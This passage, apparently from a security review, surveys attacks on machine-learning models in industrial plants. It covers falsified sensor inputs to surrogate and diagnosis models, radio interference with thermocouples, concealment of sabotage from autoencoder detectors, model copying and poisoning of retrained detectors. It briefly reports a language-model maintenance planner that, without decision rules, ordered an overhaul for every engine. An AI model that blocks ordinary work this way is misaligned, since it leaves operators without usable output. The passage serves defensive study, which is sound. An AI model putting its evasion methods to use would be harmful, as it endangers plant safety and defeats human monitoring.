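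Keeping the weights secret would not have protected these models much. Roy and colleagues also tried a white-box attack, which uses the model's internals to calculate the most damaging direction in which to change the inputs. In a direct comparison, it beat the black-box search on NOMAD with ten inputs by 82% to 66%, but it did far worse on POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, whose internals were a poor guide.

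### Why some models were easier to mislead

Roy and colleagues explain the differences with a measure they call the effective perturbation dimension. For each input *i*, they compute a sensitivity *s*ᵢ, the amount by which the whole output field responds to a small change in that input. Then

*d* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

In the wall-temperature example the sensitivities are 2, 3, 1 and 20, so *d* = 26² / 414, or about 1.6. Four equal sensitivities would give 4. *d* is roughly the number of inputs that matter, and when it is low an attacker needs to reach only a few of them. It does not measure how far those inputs can push the output, so Roy and colleagues combine it with the average size of the sensitivities.

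POD-DeepONet has a *d* of 1.0, so nearly all its sensitivity lies in one input. It was the easiest model to push past 30% by altering a single input. Altering more inputs added almost nothing, because they hardly affect the output and because the model builds every pressure or velocity field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far the output can deviate. S-DeepONet has a *d* of 4.4 and no such limit. It processes the heating profile point by point, in order, so the last few points have an outsized effect on the result, and the search found those points. MIMONet and NOMAD each have a *d* of about 32. Their sensitivity is spread over many inputs, so success rose more gradually as the search altered more of them.

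The explanation fits the four models well, but Roy and colleagues developed it on those same four. Nobody has yet used it to predict which of several new models will fail.

The team also tested whether random errors would do the same damage, changing inputs at random 50 times per test case within the same limits. Changing three inputs at random pushed S-DeepONet past 30% in 1% of cases, compared with 94.5% for the guided search, and the random rate never exceeded 8.7% for any model. The comparison was not quite even, since the guided search could try thousands of candidates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an ordinary sensor fault is much less likely than a deliberate attack to cause a very large error. Random changes still moved the output by an average of 5% to 11% with one input changed and 18% to 23% with ten, depending on the model.

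### How much of the error is the model's own

Roy and colleagues measured error against the model's own prediction from the true readings. This is a reasonable measure of harm, because the operator sees a wrong prediction whatever the cause. But it does not distinguish a model that exaggerates the effect of a false reading from one that responds to it correctly. When only one input was altered, the search on three of the four models always selected the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid, which should affect pressure and flow even in an accurate model.

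One of the paper's theorems shows that a model which accurately reproduces a physical system, including its sensitivities, must respond to a false reading much as the system would respond to a real change. Roy and colleagues conclude that accuracy makes a model vulnerable. The theorem also implies that an exact simulator would do badly on their test, so a plant with false readings would gain little by returning to slow physics codes.

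Pressure changed the most, by more than half on average in successful attacks. The reported percentages presumably refer to rescaled values, in which a modest physical change looks large, because absolute pressures in the training data ranged only from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals. An operator would also notice at once if the displayed pressure had halved. Temperature was not among the four fields the team scored, so the paper's warnings about hidden hot spots go beyond what it measured.

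In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, a follow-up from the same group, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) also ran each altered input through a physics solver and measured the model's error against the solver's answer. Because the solver received the same false input, this comparison isolates the error added by the model. An ordinary surrogate's error rose from 3.27% on clean inputs to 12.15% under attack, and the defences tested cut the error under attack to 0.83%. The rise without defences was about 3.7-fold, compared with 25- to 42-fold in the heat-exchanger paper. These figures are not directly comparable, because the follow-up used a simple textbook equation with 64 inputs and smooth bumps that covered about 20 of them. The heat-exchanger attacks would have to be repeated with a solver alongside to show how much of that error came from the false reading and how much from the model.

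### How visible the attacks were

All the successful one-input attacks on the heat-exchanger models passed a z-score test on the output. Roy and colleagues rightly present this as a blind spot in standard monitoring, but the test is a weak check for the reason the wall-temperature example showed. The result also does not hold for the stronger attacks, which altered three inputs. The test detected at least 72% of the successful three-input attacks on each model. It detected all of them on NOMAD and on S-DeepONet, where the three-input attack succeeded in 94.5% of cases.

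Some of the altered inputs would have been easy to spot before they reached the model. In the simulations, heating along the wall follows half a sine wave, so the peak determines all 100 values, and a point changed on its own no longer fits the curve. The attacks on S-DeepONet clustered at the last few points, where the heating drops almost to zero. The search limits required the attacker to insert at least 6.3 kilowatts per square metre there, nearly a third of the highest peak in the data. Comparing that value with neighbouring points would have exposed the change. Roy and colleagues argue that changes to so few inputs would also pass checks on all the inputs together, but their calculation treats the inputs as independent, and the 100 heating values are not.

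A false reading of the incoming fluid's speed or temperature breaks no pattern among the inputs, because both vary freely in the training data. A plant would most need to protect these two readings, and three of the four models could be attacked through them alone.

Roy and colleagues also start their experiment after the hardest step, assuming that the attacker can already alter readings on their way to the model, knows the sensors' types and ranges, and can run the model at will. They did not test a plant's network or instruments.

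An attacker without a copy of the model might practise on a different one. Changes to sensor readings that the search found for one design worked on another in 2% to 36% of trials, which Roy and colleagues take as a sign that several different models running side by side would be hard to fool. The evidence for this is thin. NOMAD's results are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a sample of only about eleven attacks, and for three of the four designs the changes succeeded in only 9% to 13% of trials even on the design they were found for. Many of the changes may work in only one operating state, in which case an attacker would need to know what the plant was doing at the time.

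### Wrong diagnoses for operators

A false diagnosis can prompt operators to act, whereas they may not notice a false number for a while. Since 2022 the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has been developing a support system that identifies abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant, estimates the time left before the reactor trips and suggests what to do. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024), a paper for the PSAM17 conference on safety assessment, sets out a plan to attack the system's diagnosis module.

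The main concern is a wrong diagnosis displayed with high confidence, because it could lead operators into errors. Large changes to the data would make operators suspicious, so the planned attack uses the smallest change that works. One method searches for the set of readings closest to the real ones that yields a chosen wrong diagnosis. The other starts with a change large enough to make the diagnosis wrong, then shrinks it for as long as the diagnosis stays wrong. This second method uses only the model's diagnosis and requires no other information from the model.

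The paper reports no success rates. Its only results come from a pilot analysis of which variables weigh most in the diagnosis, and when, for three kinds of accident. For a loss of coolant, the weight was spread fairly evenly over variables and time. For an excess steam demand, in which too much steam leaves the steam generators, it had one prominent peak. Chae and colleagues infer that an attacker who reached that variable could do particular damage. This resembles the argument about effective dimension, but even when a correct diagnosis depends heavily on a variable, a believable change to that variable may not be enough to produce a wrong one. Only the planned attacks could show whether it is enough, so the paper's closing remark that it has highlighted the feasibility of misdiagnosis is premature.

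Chae and colleagues leave out white-box attackers, arguing that few people could learn enough about nuclear plant software. This is optimistic if a supplier or another customer has a copy of the same model. However, the full system has a separate module that looks for unfamiliar signals and reconstructs them before they reach the diagnosis module, so an attack that works on the diagnosis module alone might fail against the two together.

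### Fault diagnosis and remaining life

Research on ordinary industrial machinery has produced more results. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) applied evasion attacks to the vibration signals that engineers use to find failing motors and bearings, which few researchers had done before. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* examined attacks that alter a single input, and did so before the heat-exchanger study. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) systematically compared six kinds of attack and five defences on three types of neural network, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical process that is a common test case for fault diagnosis.

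The more recent *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) examines how false readings affect maintenance decisions, using simulated data on aircraft engines that wear out over many operating cycles. Its model uses the last 30 cycles of sensor data to predict how many cycles remain, up to a maximum of 125. The attack adds one fixed pattern of small changes to the data. It shifted the prediction by 65.3 cycles on average, more than half the 125-cycle range. In 70% of the cases where an engine was healthy, it lowered the estimate enough to trigger the rule for immediate maintenance.

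The attacker computes this pattern once, in advance, and can then add it to any engine's data without trial runs during the attack or knowledge of the engine's current state. This would suit an attacker who cannot see into an isolated plant. However, the pattern can alter every value in the 30-cycle window, so the attacker must control the whole stream of sensor data. An attacker could do that by taking over the historian, but not by physically tampering with one or two instruments.

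Arunkumar and colleagues then passed the false estimates to a language model that acted as a maintenance planner. With written decision rules and a warning prompt, the model made a harmful decision in 54% of the attacked cases where harm was possible. Without the rules it made none, but only because it ordered an overhaul every time, even for healthy engines with true readings, which made it useless as a planner.

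This fixed pattern makes healthy engines look worn, which wastes money. The opposite error is much worse, since the team's cost model assigns $50,000 to a missed failure and $200 to an unnecessary repair. The team considered a system that checks only whether the predicted life lies in a possible range. They calculated that an attacker able to shift the prediction by up to 65 cycles could make a failing engine appear to need no action in 15% of the cases where failure was near. This assumes the attacker can produce any shift up to that size, so the 15% is an upper limit rather than a measured success rate.

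The same study shows why testing a defence only against a fixed attack can be misleading. A statistical detector that compares all the sensor values together stopped every false alarm from the fixed pattern, but when the attackers redesigned their changes to stay just under its threshold, they caused false alarms in 50% of the healthy cases. A model trained on attacked data gave false alarms in 4% of healthy cases at first, but in 49% when the attacker adapted to it. If a supplier reports only results against fixed attacks, they provide very little evidence about how the defence would perform against a determined attacker.

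### Falsifying a reading at the instrument

All these experiments altered data in a computer. An attacker on site could instead falsify the measurement before it is digitized. El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, describe two hypothetical cases of tampering with a nuclear plant's sensors. False vibration readings from a turbine could force a needless shutdown, and falsely normal containment readings during an emergency could delay the response.

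An attacker may not have to touch a sensor to falsify its reading. A thermocouple, for example, is a pair of joined metals that produces a tiny voltage depending on temperature. An amplifier enlarges the voltage and a converter turns it into a number before the reading enters a network. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that radio interference can change the reading at the amplifier.

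Wires and circuit parts pick up the interference as a rapidly alternating voltage. The amplifier's transistors respond slightly out of proportion to their input, so they turn part of this voltage into a steady one, an effect called rectification. Filters can remove the alternating voltage, but the steady voltage adds to the sensor's signal and passes through later filters because it looks like a real temperature signal. It grows with the square of the interference's strength and can push the reading up or down depending on the interference, so an attacker can steer the reading as well as disturb it.

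In the best-known test, Tu and colleagues aimed interference at an infant incubator from one to two metres away. This made its control system heat the cabin to 38.5 °C in one trial and cool it to 29 °C in another. Both temperatures are dangerous for a newborn, but the temperature alarms did not sound. The researchers also affected laboratory heating equipment and 3D printers. Thermocouples, resistance sensors and thermistors all have this weakness, and together they account for most electrical temperature measurement in industry.

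The attack may be harder to carry out on a reactor's instruments than on these devices. It works on circuits with poor protection against noise, and industrial instruments often have metal housings and shielded cables. Tu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can see the displayed temperature or an indicator light while adjusting the interference, at least at the start. Inside a plant, this would require an accomplice or a hidden camera. An insider might find it easier to warm or cool the probe directly, a method the study left out.

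Others have applied the finding to industrial plants without new tests. INCIBE's *Attacks on analog sensors in OT*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that process sensors often use the same kind of amplifier and that neither the sensors nor their calibration tools have security measures of their own. Control Global's *ANALOG sensors can be hacked and OT network monitoring can’t detect it* adds that network-monitoring software cannot detect the interference. The interference acts on the sensor itself, so the message that crosses the network is still authentic and comes from an authentic sender.

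No experiment described here falsified a real sensor's readings to make a machine-learning model predict wrongly. Tu and colleagues deceived simple temperature controls, and Roy and colleagues altered the inputs of a model that had no real sensors. Interference seems too coarse to reproduce the engine study's pattern, which requires small, exact changes throughout a stream of data. It is better suited to attacking a model that depends heavily on one reading, such as the temperature of the incoming fluid, because an imprecise change in the right direction may be enough.

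Plants usually guard against a single bad reading by comparing several sensors that measure the same quantity. Control Global warns that interference could defeat this check by acting on a component the sensors share. If three identical sensors sit side by side and all drift by the same amount, their readings still agree and the model receives the false value. Sensors of different types in different places would be harder to shift together.

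## Hiding an attack from learned detectors

Comparing three thermometers in the same pipe reveals a false reading only if they disagree. A learned detector compares readings from every instrument that feeds it and raises an alarm when they no longer fit together as they did in normal operation. Someone who is damaging a process therefore has to hide the damage from the detector as well as from the operators. To hide it from the detector, the attacker tries to keep the detector's error below a limit, whereas an attacker who wants a wrong prediction tries to push a model's output as far as possible.

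### How an autoencoder detector works

Many learned detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the readings it receives. Its middle layer usually has fewer nodes than there are readings, so the network can reproduce them only by learning relations between them, such as a flow that always follows the speed of a pump. When an attack breaks one of these relations, the network's output still roughly follows the old relation, so it differs from the readings. Training requires no examples of attacks, which suits industry because few plants have recordings of real ones.

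For *n* readings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and their reconstructions *x̂*₁ to *x̂*ₙ, the detector computes the average squared error

*ε* = [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²] / *n*

and raises an alarm when *ε* exceeds a threshold *θ*. Designers often average *ε* over the last minute or so, which cuts false alarms but can let a brief anomaly pass.

Even without a clever attacker, an autoencoder may miss small false changes. They look much like the training data, so it may reconstruct them almost as well as true readings. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes a detector that instead predicts each new measurement and monitors the pattern of prediction errors for shifts. On one stealthy attack in data from a water-treatment testbed, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, against 88 seconds for a reconstruction-based detector.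 The two had almost the same F1 score over the whole dataset, 0.832 and 0.825, so the gain was mainly in speed on that attack.

### Why the false readings must fit together

A small invented example shows the obstacle an attacker faces. Four sensors at a pumping station, with readings scaled from 0 to 1, always rise and fall together. A simple autoencoder reconstructs each reading as the average of the four, and the alarm threshold *θ* is 0.01. In normal operation, all four sensors read 0.8 and the reconstruction error *ε* is zero. If an attack lowers the fourth reading to 0.5, the average falls to 0.725 and *ε* rises to about 0.017, which exceeds *θ* and triggers the alarm.

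Suppose the attacker controls only the fourth signal and replaces it with a genuine value from yesterday, when the station was running slowly and all four sensors read 0.3. That value is normal for the sensor, but it differs from the other three readings even more than the true reading does, so *ε* rises to 0.047. Sending 0.7 instead would lower *ε* to about 0.002 and stop the alarm, even though the fourth sensor may never have read 0.7 while the others read 0.8.

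To hide a falsified reading, an attacker has to know roughly what the other sensors are reading at that moment and how they relate to the falsified one, because a value that looks normal by itself is not enough. An attacker who controls every signal does not need this knowledge and can replay a complete recording, in which all the values fit together because they once occurred together.

### Attacks on two water systems

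*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of this problem. It considers an attacker who is already manipulating the process and can also alter some of the readings sent from the controllers to the supervisory system, where the detector gets its data. The main target was an existing open-source autoencoder detector whose threshold lay above 99.5% of its reconstruction errors on the training data.

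The team used data from two water systems. The data from a simulated distribution network had 43 variables recorded every 15 minutes and covered a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The data from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore, had 82 variables recorded every second and covered 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. The team measured recall, the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged. Before any concealment, recall was only 0.60 on the simulated network and 0.68 on WADI.

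The white-box attacker in this study has a working copy of the detector that it can query at every step. The attack finds the reading with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the best one. It then moves on to the next reading, repeating the process until *ε* falls below the threshold or time runs out. On WADI, this took an average of 0.6 seconds per step on an ordinary laptop.

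The black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses some detector of this general type, and never queries it. The attacker records normal traffic and trains a second autoencoder on it. During the attack, this autoencoder converts the abnormal readings into ones that resemble normal operation, and the attacker forwards the result. This takes a few milliseconds. It works because the detector and the attacker's autoencoder both learn the regularities of the plant.

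The table gives the detector's recall under each method, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. "Best four" means the four sensors most useful to the attacker.

| Readings the attacker can change | No concealment | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Simulated network, best four | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Simulated network, one substation | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
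| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| WADI, best four | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| WADI, one substation | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The study is best known for showing that altering four of 82 sensors cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12. That result assumes a white-box attacker. For each attack, the team also chose the four sensors in hindsight, picking those that an unrestricted attacker had changed most often. An attacker without knowledge of the detector lowered recall to 0.27 with the same number of sensors. On the simulated network, altering four sensors had much less effect.

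Recall is also measured over seconds of attack rather than whole attacks. At a recall of 0.12, the detector still flags about one attacked second in eight, and an operator who follows up a single alarm might discover the attack. Readers cannot tell from the average whether those alarms were spread over all 15 attacks or came from one or two that the attacker failed to hide.

Partial replay is unreliable because its success depends on which sensors the attacker happens to control. In many of the tests by Erba and colleagues, it made attacks easier to detect, for the reason that the pumping-station example illustrates. Replaying 25 of the 43 variables on the simulated network raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94, and replaying 30 of the 82 on WADI raised it to 0.89. Replaying the best four sensors on WADI, however, cut recall to 0.44, and replaying one substation of the simulated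 network worked about as well as the two cleverer methods. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but these last two results show that the figure is not a firm limit.

### One substation, other detectors and a live trial

The one-substation rows are probably the most realistic, since an intruder is more likely to take over one controller than to choose four ideal sensors around the plant. In those rows the attacker could read all the traffic but change only one substation's data. A further test used a black-box attacker who could neither read nor change anything beyond that substation. Losing sight of the rest of the plant weakened the attack fairly little. The detector flagged around four in ten attacked moments, with a recall of 0.39 on the simulated network and 0.45 on WADI.

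The black-box attack also worked on detectors of other designs. On the simulated network, the team built one detector from an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier time steps, and another from a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the data. They attacked both without changing the attacker's network. When the attacker controlled all 43 readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional network. With four readings, it fell only to 0.38 and 0.50, respectively. A plant therefore gains little by replacing one reconstruction-based detector with another, at least against an intruder who controls most of the signals.

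Finally, the team ran the attack live on the WADI testbed. They trained the detector on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors sampled every ten seconds, and then manipulated the equipment in five ways for one to 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the team did not hide them, and none when the team hid them with either the white-box or the black-box method. The researchers altered the readings only in simulation and gave the attacker control of every sensor. The trial shows that the calculation is fast enough for a running plant, but it does not test an intruder confined to one substation.

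### Detectors trained on labelled attacks

Some detectors learn from examples of both attacks and normal data, and classify new readings as malicious or benign. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, tested two of these, a random forest and a single decision tree, on data from a small laboratory power grid. Each record had 128 entries, mostly voltages, currents and phase angles. About 70% of the records were malicious, a far higher share than would occur in any real grid.

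The attacker in this study had the full dataset but did not know which model the defender used. The attacker trained a separate neural network on the data, found the entries that most influenced its classifications, and changed them. The attack relied on these changes also misleading the defender's model. In the worst case, the decision tree missed 55% of the altered malicious records and the random forest missed 44%.

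Anthi and colleagues say in their summary that performance fell by 20 and 16 percentage points. The second figure does not match their results, in which the random forest's F1 score on the test data falls from 0.67 to 0.57. They also do not describe checking whether the altered voltages and currents could occur together in a real grid, so a simple test of electrical consistency might have caught some of them.

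The method's outcome depended heavily on two settings, which govern how many entries to change and by how much. With one combination, the random forest missed only 5% of the altered records, and for most combinations its overall score went up. The researchers found the damaging settings by trying many and observing the target's response. An attacker who gets no response, as may happen with an isolated plant, would have to guess, and a wrong guess could make the attack easier to detect.

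### Changing the timing instead of the values

The more recent *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that delays messages instead of falsifying readings. It was tried on a testbed that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, under a standard Siemens controller. The attacker sits between the controller and the units that connect it to valves and level sensors, and holds back some messages so that valves open or close a little late, with the aim of wearing out the valves and spoiling the mixture over time. A cautious version of the attack put the process about 3% off its set values, and an aggressive version about 9%.

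Two programs carry out the attack, one choosing when to delay and for how long, the other choosing which messages. Both learned by trial and error in a simulation, where they earned more reward for disruption and less for behaviour that a detector would notice. The team then tested them against five neural-network detectors. When the attacker simply delayed messages at random, the detectors had a recall of between 0.84 and 0.99. The cautious version did better, by an amount that depended on what the attacker knew:

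| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Partial | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Complete | 0.001 or less |

Against an attacker with no knowledge, the detectors reached a recall of 0.70, but only about half of their alarms were correct, compared with at least 82% under random delays. Operators who find that every second alarm is false may stop acting on them. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to suit batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are common, and to work poorly against fast motion control and safety functions, where even a few milliseconds would be noticeable.

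*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) describes an attack that needs even less information. Detectors that watch network traffic usually divide it into short windows, two seconds long in this study, and compute a few statistics for each, such as the number of messages. An intruder can change these statistics by shifting the timing of malicious messages by up to a second, which can move them into a neighbouring window. The intruder needs only a rough idea of the window length, and does not need queries, a copy of the detector or recordings of normal traffic.

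The results varied widely. For one slow flooding attack, the detectors missed between 85% and 96% of the windows they had originally caught. For four kinds of attack in another dataset, they missed at most 1.4%. Some of the missed windows were ones that the attack had emptied completely, leaving nothing to classify. The method hides network intrusions but not what happens to the physical process, so a detector that reads temperatures and pressures would be unaffected.

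### What secrecy is worth

Isolation might protect a detector by keeping its design secret and by stopping outsiders from sending it trial inputs. Experiments support this only in part. On Erba and colleagues' simulated network, knowing the detector gave the attacker no advantage, whether the attacker controlled every reading or one substation. On WADI, secrecy kept recall about 0.24 higher in both cases. On the mixing testbed, recall was 0.70 when the detector was secret and practically zero when the attacker knew it.

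The results probably varied because the attackers had to guess different things. In the water systems, the black-box attacker saw the same sensor values as the detector, so learning how the plant behaves was nearly as useful as learning how the detector works. On the mixing testbed, the attacker had to evade detectors that computed various statistics from the traffic, without knowing which ones. A plant can keep its choice of statistics private, but anyone who has its data can learn how its pumps and tanks behave.

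Secrecy also offers little protection unless it is nearly complete. On the mixing testbed, attackers with only partial knowledge cut the detector's recall by at least half. An attacker might learn that much from a supplier's brochure or from another site that uses the same detector.

Blocking trial inputs gives only limited protection. Erba and colleagues ruled out queries because each one might set off the alarm, and their black-box attack still succeeded. An air gap that prevents queries would not hinder that attacker. It does hinder attackers who have to tune an attack by watching the target, as the power-grid results suggest. It also helps stop attackers who learn about a plant by disturbing it slightly and watching what happens. Such probing is risky in any case. In *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026), most of the probing levels tested set off the detectors.

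### Copying a model from its records

An attacker may be able to rebuild a secret model without direct access to it. In the Idaho National Laboratory report *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) tested this on models trained with data from reactor simulators. They gave standard model-building software a list of inputs and the original model's corresponding outputs. The software tried many kinds of model and kept the one whose outputs best matched the original's.

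Copying worked very well on simple models. One original model sorted simulated readings into eleven kinds of disturbance, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and its copies matched its answers at least 98% of the time. Copying another, which only separated normal from abnormal operation, required 625 records. The quicker copying runs took about three and a half minutes on average.

Neural networks were harder to copy, and Spirito and colleagues suggest that a more complex model may deter copying somewhat. Their evidence is weak, because the neural networks did different jobs from the simple models. Neither network used plant data. One recognised handwritten digits and was copied with 96% agreement. The other continued artificial wave patterns, and its copies did this only moderately well.

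A detector of any design may be harder to copy than these results suggest. Every output of the eleven-way model was informative, but a detector's log may read "normal" for months, which reveals almost nothing about where the threshold lies. The log becomes far more useful to a thief if the plant also stores the error *ε* at each moment. Even a copy that agrees with the original on 98% of ordinary records may differ from it close to the threshold, where a concealment attack has to work.

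An attacker can copy the model without a live connection, but needs the plant's records. Spirito and colleagues imagine the attacker getting them by bribing or deceiving an operator, stealing a badge, or posing as a maintenance contractor. They conclude that protecting the data is a much better defence than choosing a complicated model. If a plant's exported archive includes the model's outputs alongside the sensor readings, the office copy of the archive contains everything the experiment used.

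### The access an attacker still needs

Stolen records would also be useful to Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker, who needs only examples of normal operation and not a copy of the detector. Training on a quarter of the available recordings, a little over three days' worth for WADI, gave results about as good as training on the full set. The attacker could train the concealing network off-site and bring it to the plant as a finished file.

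But an attacker cannot hide an attack with records alone. They must also alter live signals inside the plant while damaging the process. On the mixing testbed, the attacker needed a position between a controller and its valves. In an isolated plant, these steps require an insider, an infected laptop or a planted device, and isolation protects the plant mainly by making these steps harder. Stuxnet's operators managed them, and their replay of recorded values is an example of the easiest case for concealment, because the controller itself sent the false values.

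How hard it is to hide an attack also depends on where the detector is. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter the readings on the historian or on the detector's computer instead of in the plant network. If a plant places its detector at the business level, as in the Purdue reactor trial, an accomplice who breaks into the office network could conceal an insider's sabotage without crossing the diode.

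A detector inside the boundary avoids that exposure, but its choice of signals still matters. Two of the four test scenarios in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) involve a split view, in which the supervisory records look normal while the records closer to the equipment still contain the attack. A detector that reads only the historian would receive the false version. If it also read the traffic at the controllers, the attacker would have to falsify both sets of records and keep them consistent.

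## Corrupted training data

An attacker who hides an attack by falsifying live readings has to keep falsifying them while the damage is under way. With data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the records a model learns from beforehand, so that an attack weeks or months later resembles what the model learned as normal.

### Why plants retrain their models

Plants retrain models to correct the drift caused by worn pumps, fouled heat exchangers and replaced instruments. A reactor's behaviour also shifts as its fuel burns up, then shifts back after refuelling. Mena (2019), in *Reactor Transient Classification Using Machine Learning*, therefore had to consider both the age of the core and its power output when training models to recognise disturbances. Yockey trained the digital twins in the reactor test bed only on data for the beginning of a core's life. A plant that starts to vary its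 output with demand after years at full power also produces readings unlike any in the training data.

Drift can make a model useless. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites an experiment in which a detector trained on recordings from a test plant was useless on newer recordings from the same plant until the researchers retrained it.

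Each retraining gives attackers a way to alter the model despite the network's isolation. Anyone who can tamper with the sensor readings, archived data or labels used for training can influence the model's weights without access to the model file, because the plant's staff retrain the model on the corrupted data.

### False labels

A label is the category assigned to a training record, such as "normal" or "loss of coolant". Label flipping changes the labels but not the readings, so checking the readings for impossible values does not reveal the attack. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), deep networks are highly susceptible because they fit both true and false labels.

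Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. An engineer may export a month of data from the historian and forget to remove the hours of an intrusion test. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) simulated such mistakes by adding attack records to the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, in amounts from 1% to 10%. The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 2,800 records, or some 46 minutes of operation.

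Detectors that judge a record by its distance from similar records degraded most, presumably because new attack records resembled the attack records in the training data. Neural networks did moderately well. Four other methods stayed fairly stable, including one based on principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises how all the readings vary together. Good scores on clean data did not predict which detectors would stay stable. PCA may be less stable under deliberate attacks, since Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially designed poisoned data distorted PCA detectors in particular.

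Tanya Sharma of Georgia Tech tested label flipping for the Idaho National Laboratory report by Spirito and colleagues. An algorithm chose which training labels to flip to do the most damage, up to a set limit. As the number of flips rose, accuracy fell significantly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new record the most common label among the most similar training records. A linear classifier showed no clear pattern, but its accuracy was only about 72% before the attack. The limits Sharma considered ran to half the labels or more, so the experiments do not establish how few flips are enough to do damage. The same chapter also reports a drop in accuracy from about 94% to 50%, but that came from altering test records, which is evasion, rather than from corrupting training data.

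Idaho State University, the laboratory's other partner, tried a subtler method that leaves every label correct. The method alters a few training samples, too slightly for them to look unusual, so that a model retrained on them misclassifies one chosen case. *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (Spirito, Kerby and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team had generated the samples but had not yet retrained a model on them.

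### Simulators and suppliers

Serious reactor faults are rare, so engineers have few recordings of them to learn from. Mena's examples, which covered four kinds of disturbance and normal operation, all came from a simulator. Anyone who changes one setting in such a simulator, like how fast a valve closes, corrupts every run. The records are still consistent with one another because the simulator used the same wrong physics for all of them.

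Engineers can check simulated normal operation against the real plant, but to check a simulated accident that the plant has never had, they would need a second simulator from an independent source. A supplier's dataset is similarly hard to check if the customer receives only the finished records and cannot trace them back to instruments. The risk from a corrupted simulator is theoretical here, because none of the experiments described tested it.

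### A threshold that follows the data

Slow drift requires neither false labels nor access to the archive. Suppose a detector monitors the water level in a tank, normally 50 cm, and raises an alarm when the reading is more than 5 cm above a running average. After each week without an alarm, it refits the average:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × this week's mean reading

The attacker controls the level sensor and wants it to report 70 cm, because the controller then shuts off the inflow and the tank runs dry. The alarm threshold is 55 cm, so a reading of 70 would trigger the alarm. The attacker reports 54 instead, which raises the average to 50.4 and the threshold to 55.4. The next week a reading of 54.4 passes, and the threshold rises to 55.8. It rises by 0.4 cm with every accepted batch, and after 38 weeks it stands at 70.2 cm, so the false reading of 70 passes.

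A narrower margin slows the attacker. If the alarm sounds at 2.5 cm above the average and the attacker stays at 2 cm, the same result takes 88 weeks.

### Two studies of poisoned detectors

A neural network that compares several signals should be harder to shift with corrupted training data than a single threshold. Two studies led by Moshe Kravchik at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, which both first appeared in 2020, tested this on autoencoder detectors with SWaT data and reached quite different conclusions.

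All the studies assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector but controls only one sensor, and that the same false value reaches both the controller and the detector. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to change the signal in small steps. The poisoned detector must also not start raising false alarms on clean data. One attack method moves the signal part of the way towards its target, retrains the detector, and takes a smaller step whenever an alarm sounds. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the false data would change the detector's weights.

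Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried to poison the detector so that it would miss ten attacks from the SWaT recordings. They failed with all ten at full size. When they shrank the attacks, four went undetected, but one of these was already below the alarm threshold without poisoning. Halving the threshold stopped that one, and modelling two more related signals stopped the other three.

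The detector was hardest to manipulate when a false reading lay beyond anything in its training data. In one attack, the reported tank level reached 1.81 on a scale where 1 was the highest normal value. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated", because physical laws link the signals.

In their 2021 study, Kravchik and colleagues kept seven of the ten attacks but now built them by altering normal data, because the recordings do not contain the true water levels during the attacks. No false reading then differed from the true one by more than the sensor's full normal range. The team also modelled three or four signals from the start and varied the length of the window, the stretch of data the detector examines at once.

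For the 2020 study, the table lists the largest attack that passed and the attack's original size, on a scale where the normal range is 1. For the 2021 study, it lists the number of poisoning samples that the step-by-step method needed.

| False level reading | 2020: largest size that passed | 2021: window of 2 steps | 2021: window of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
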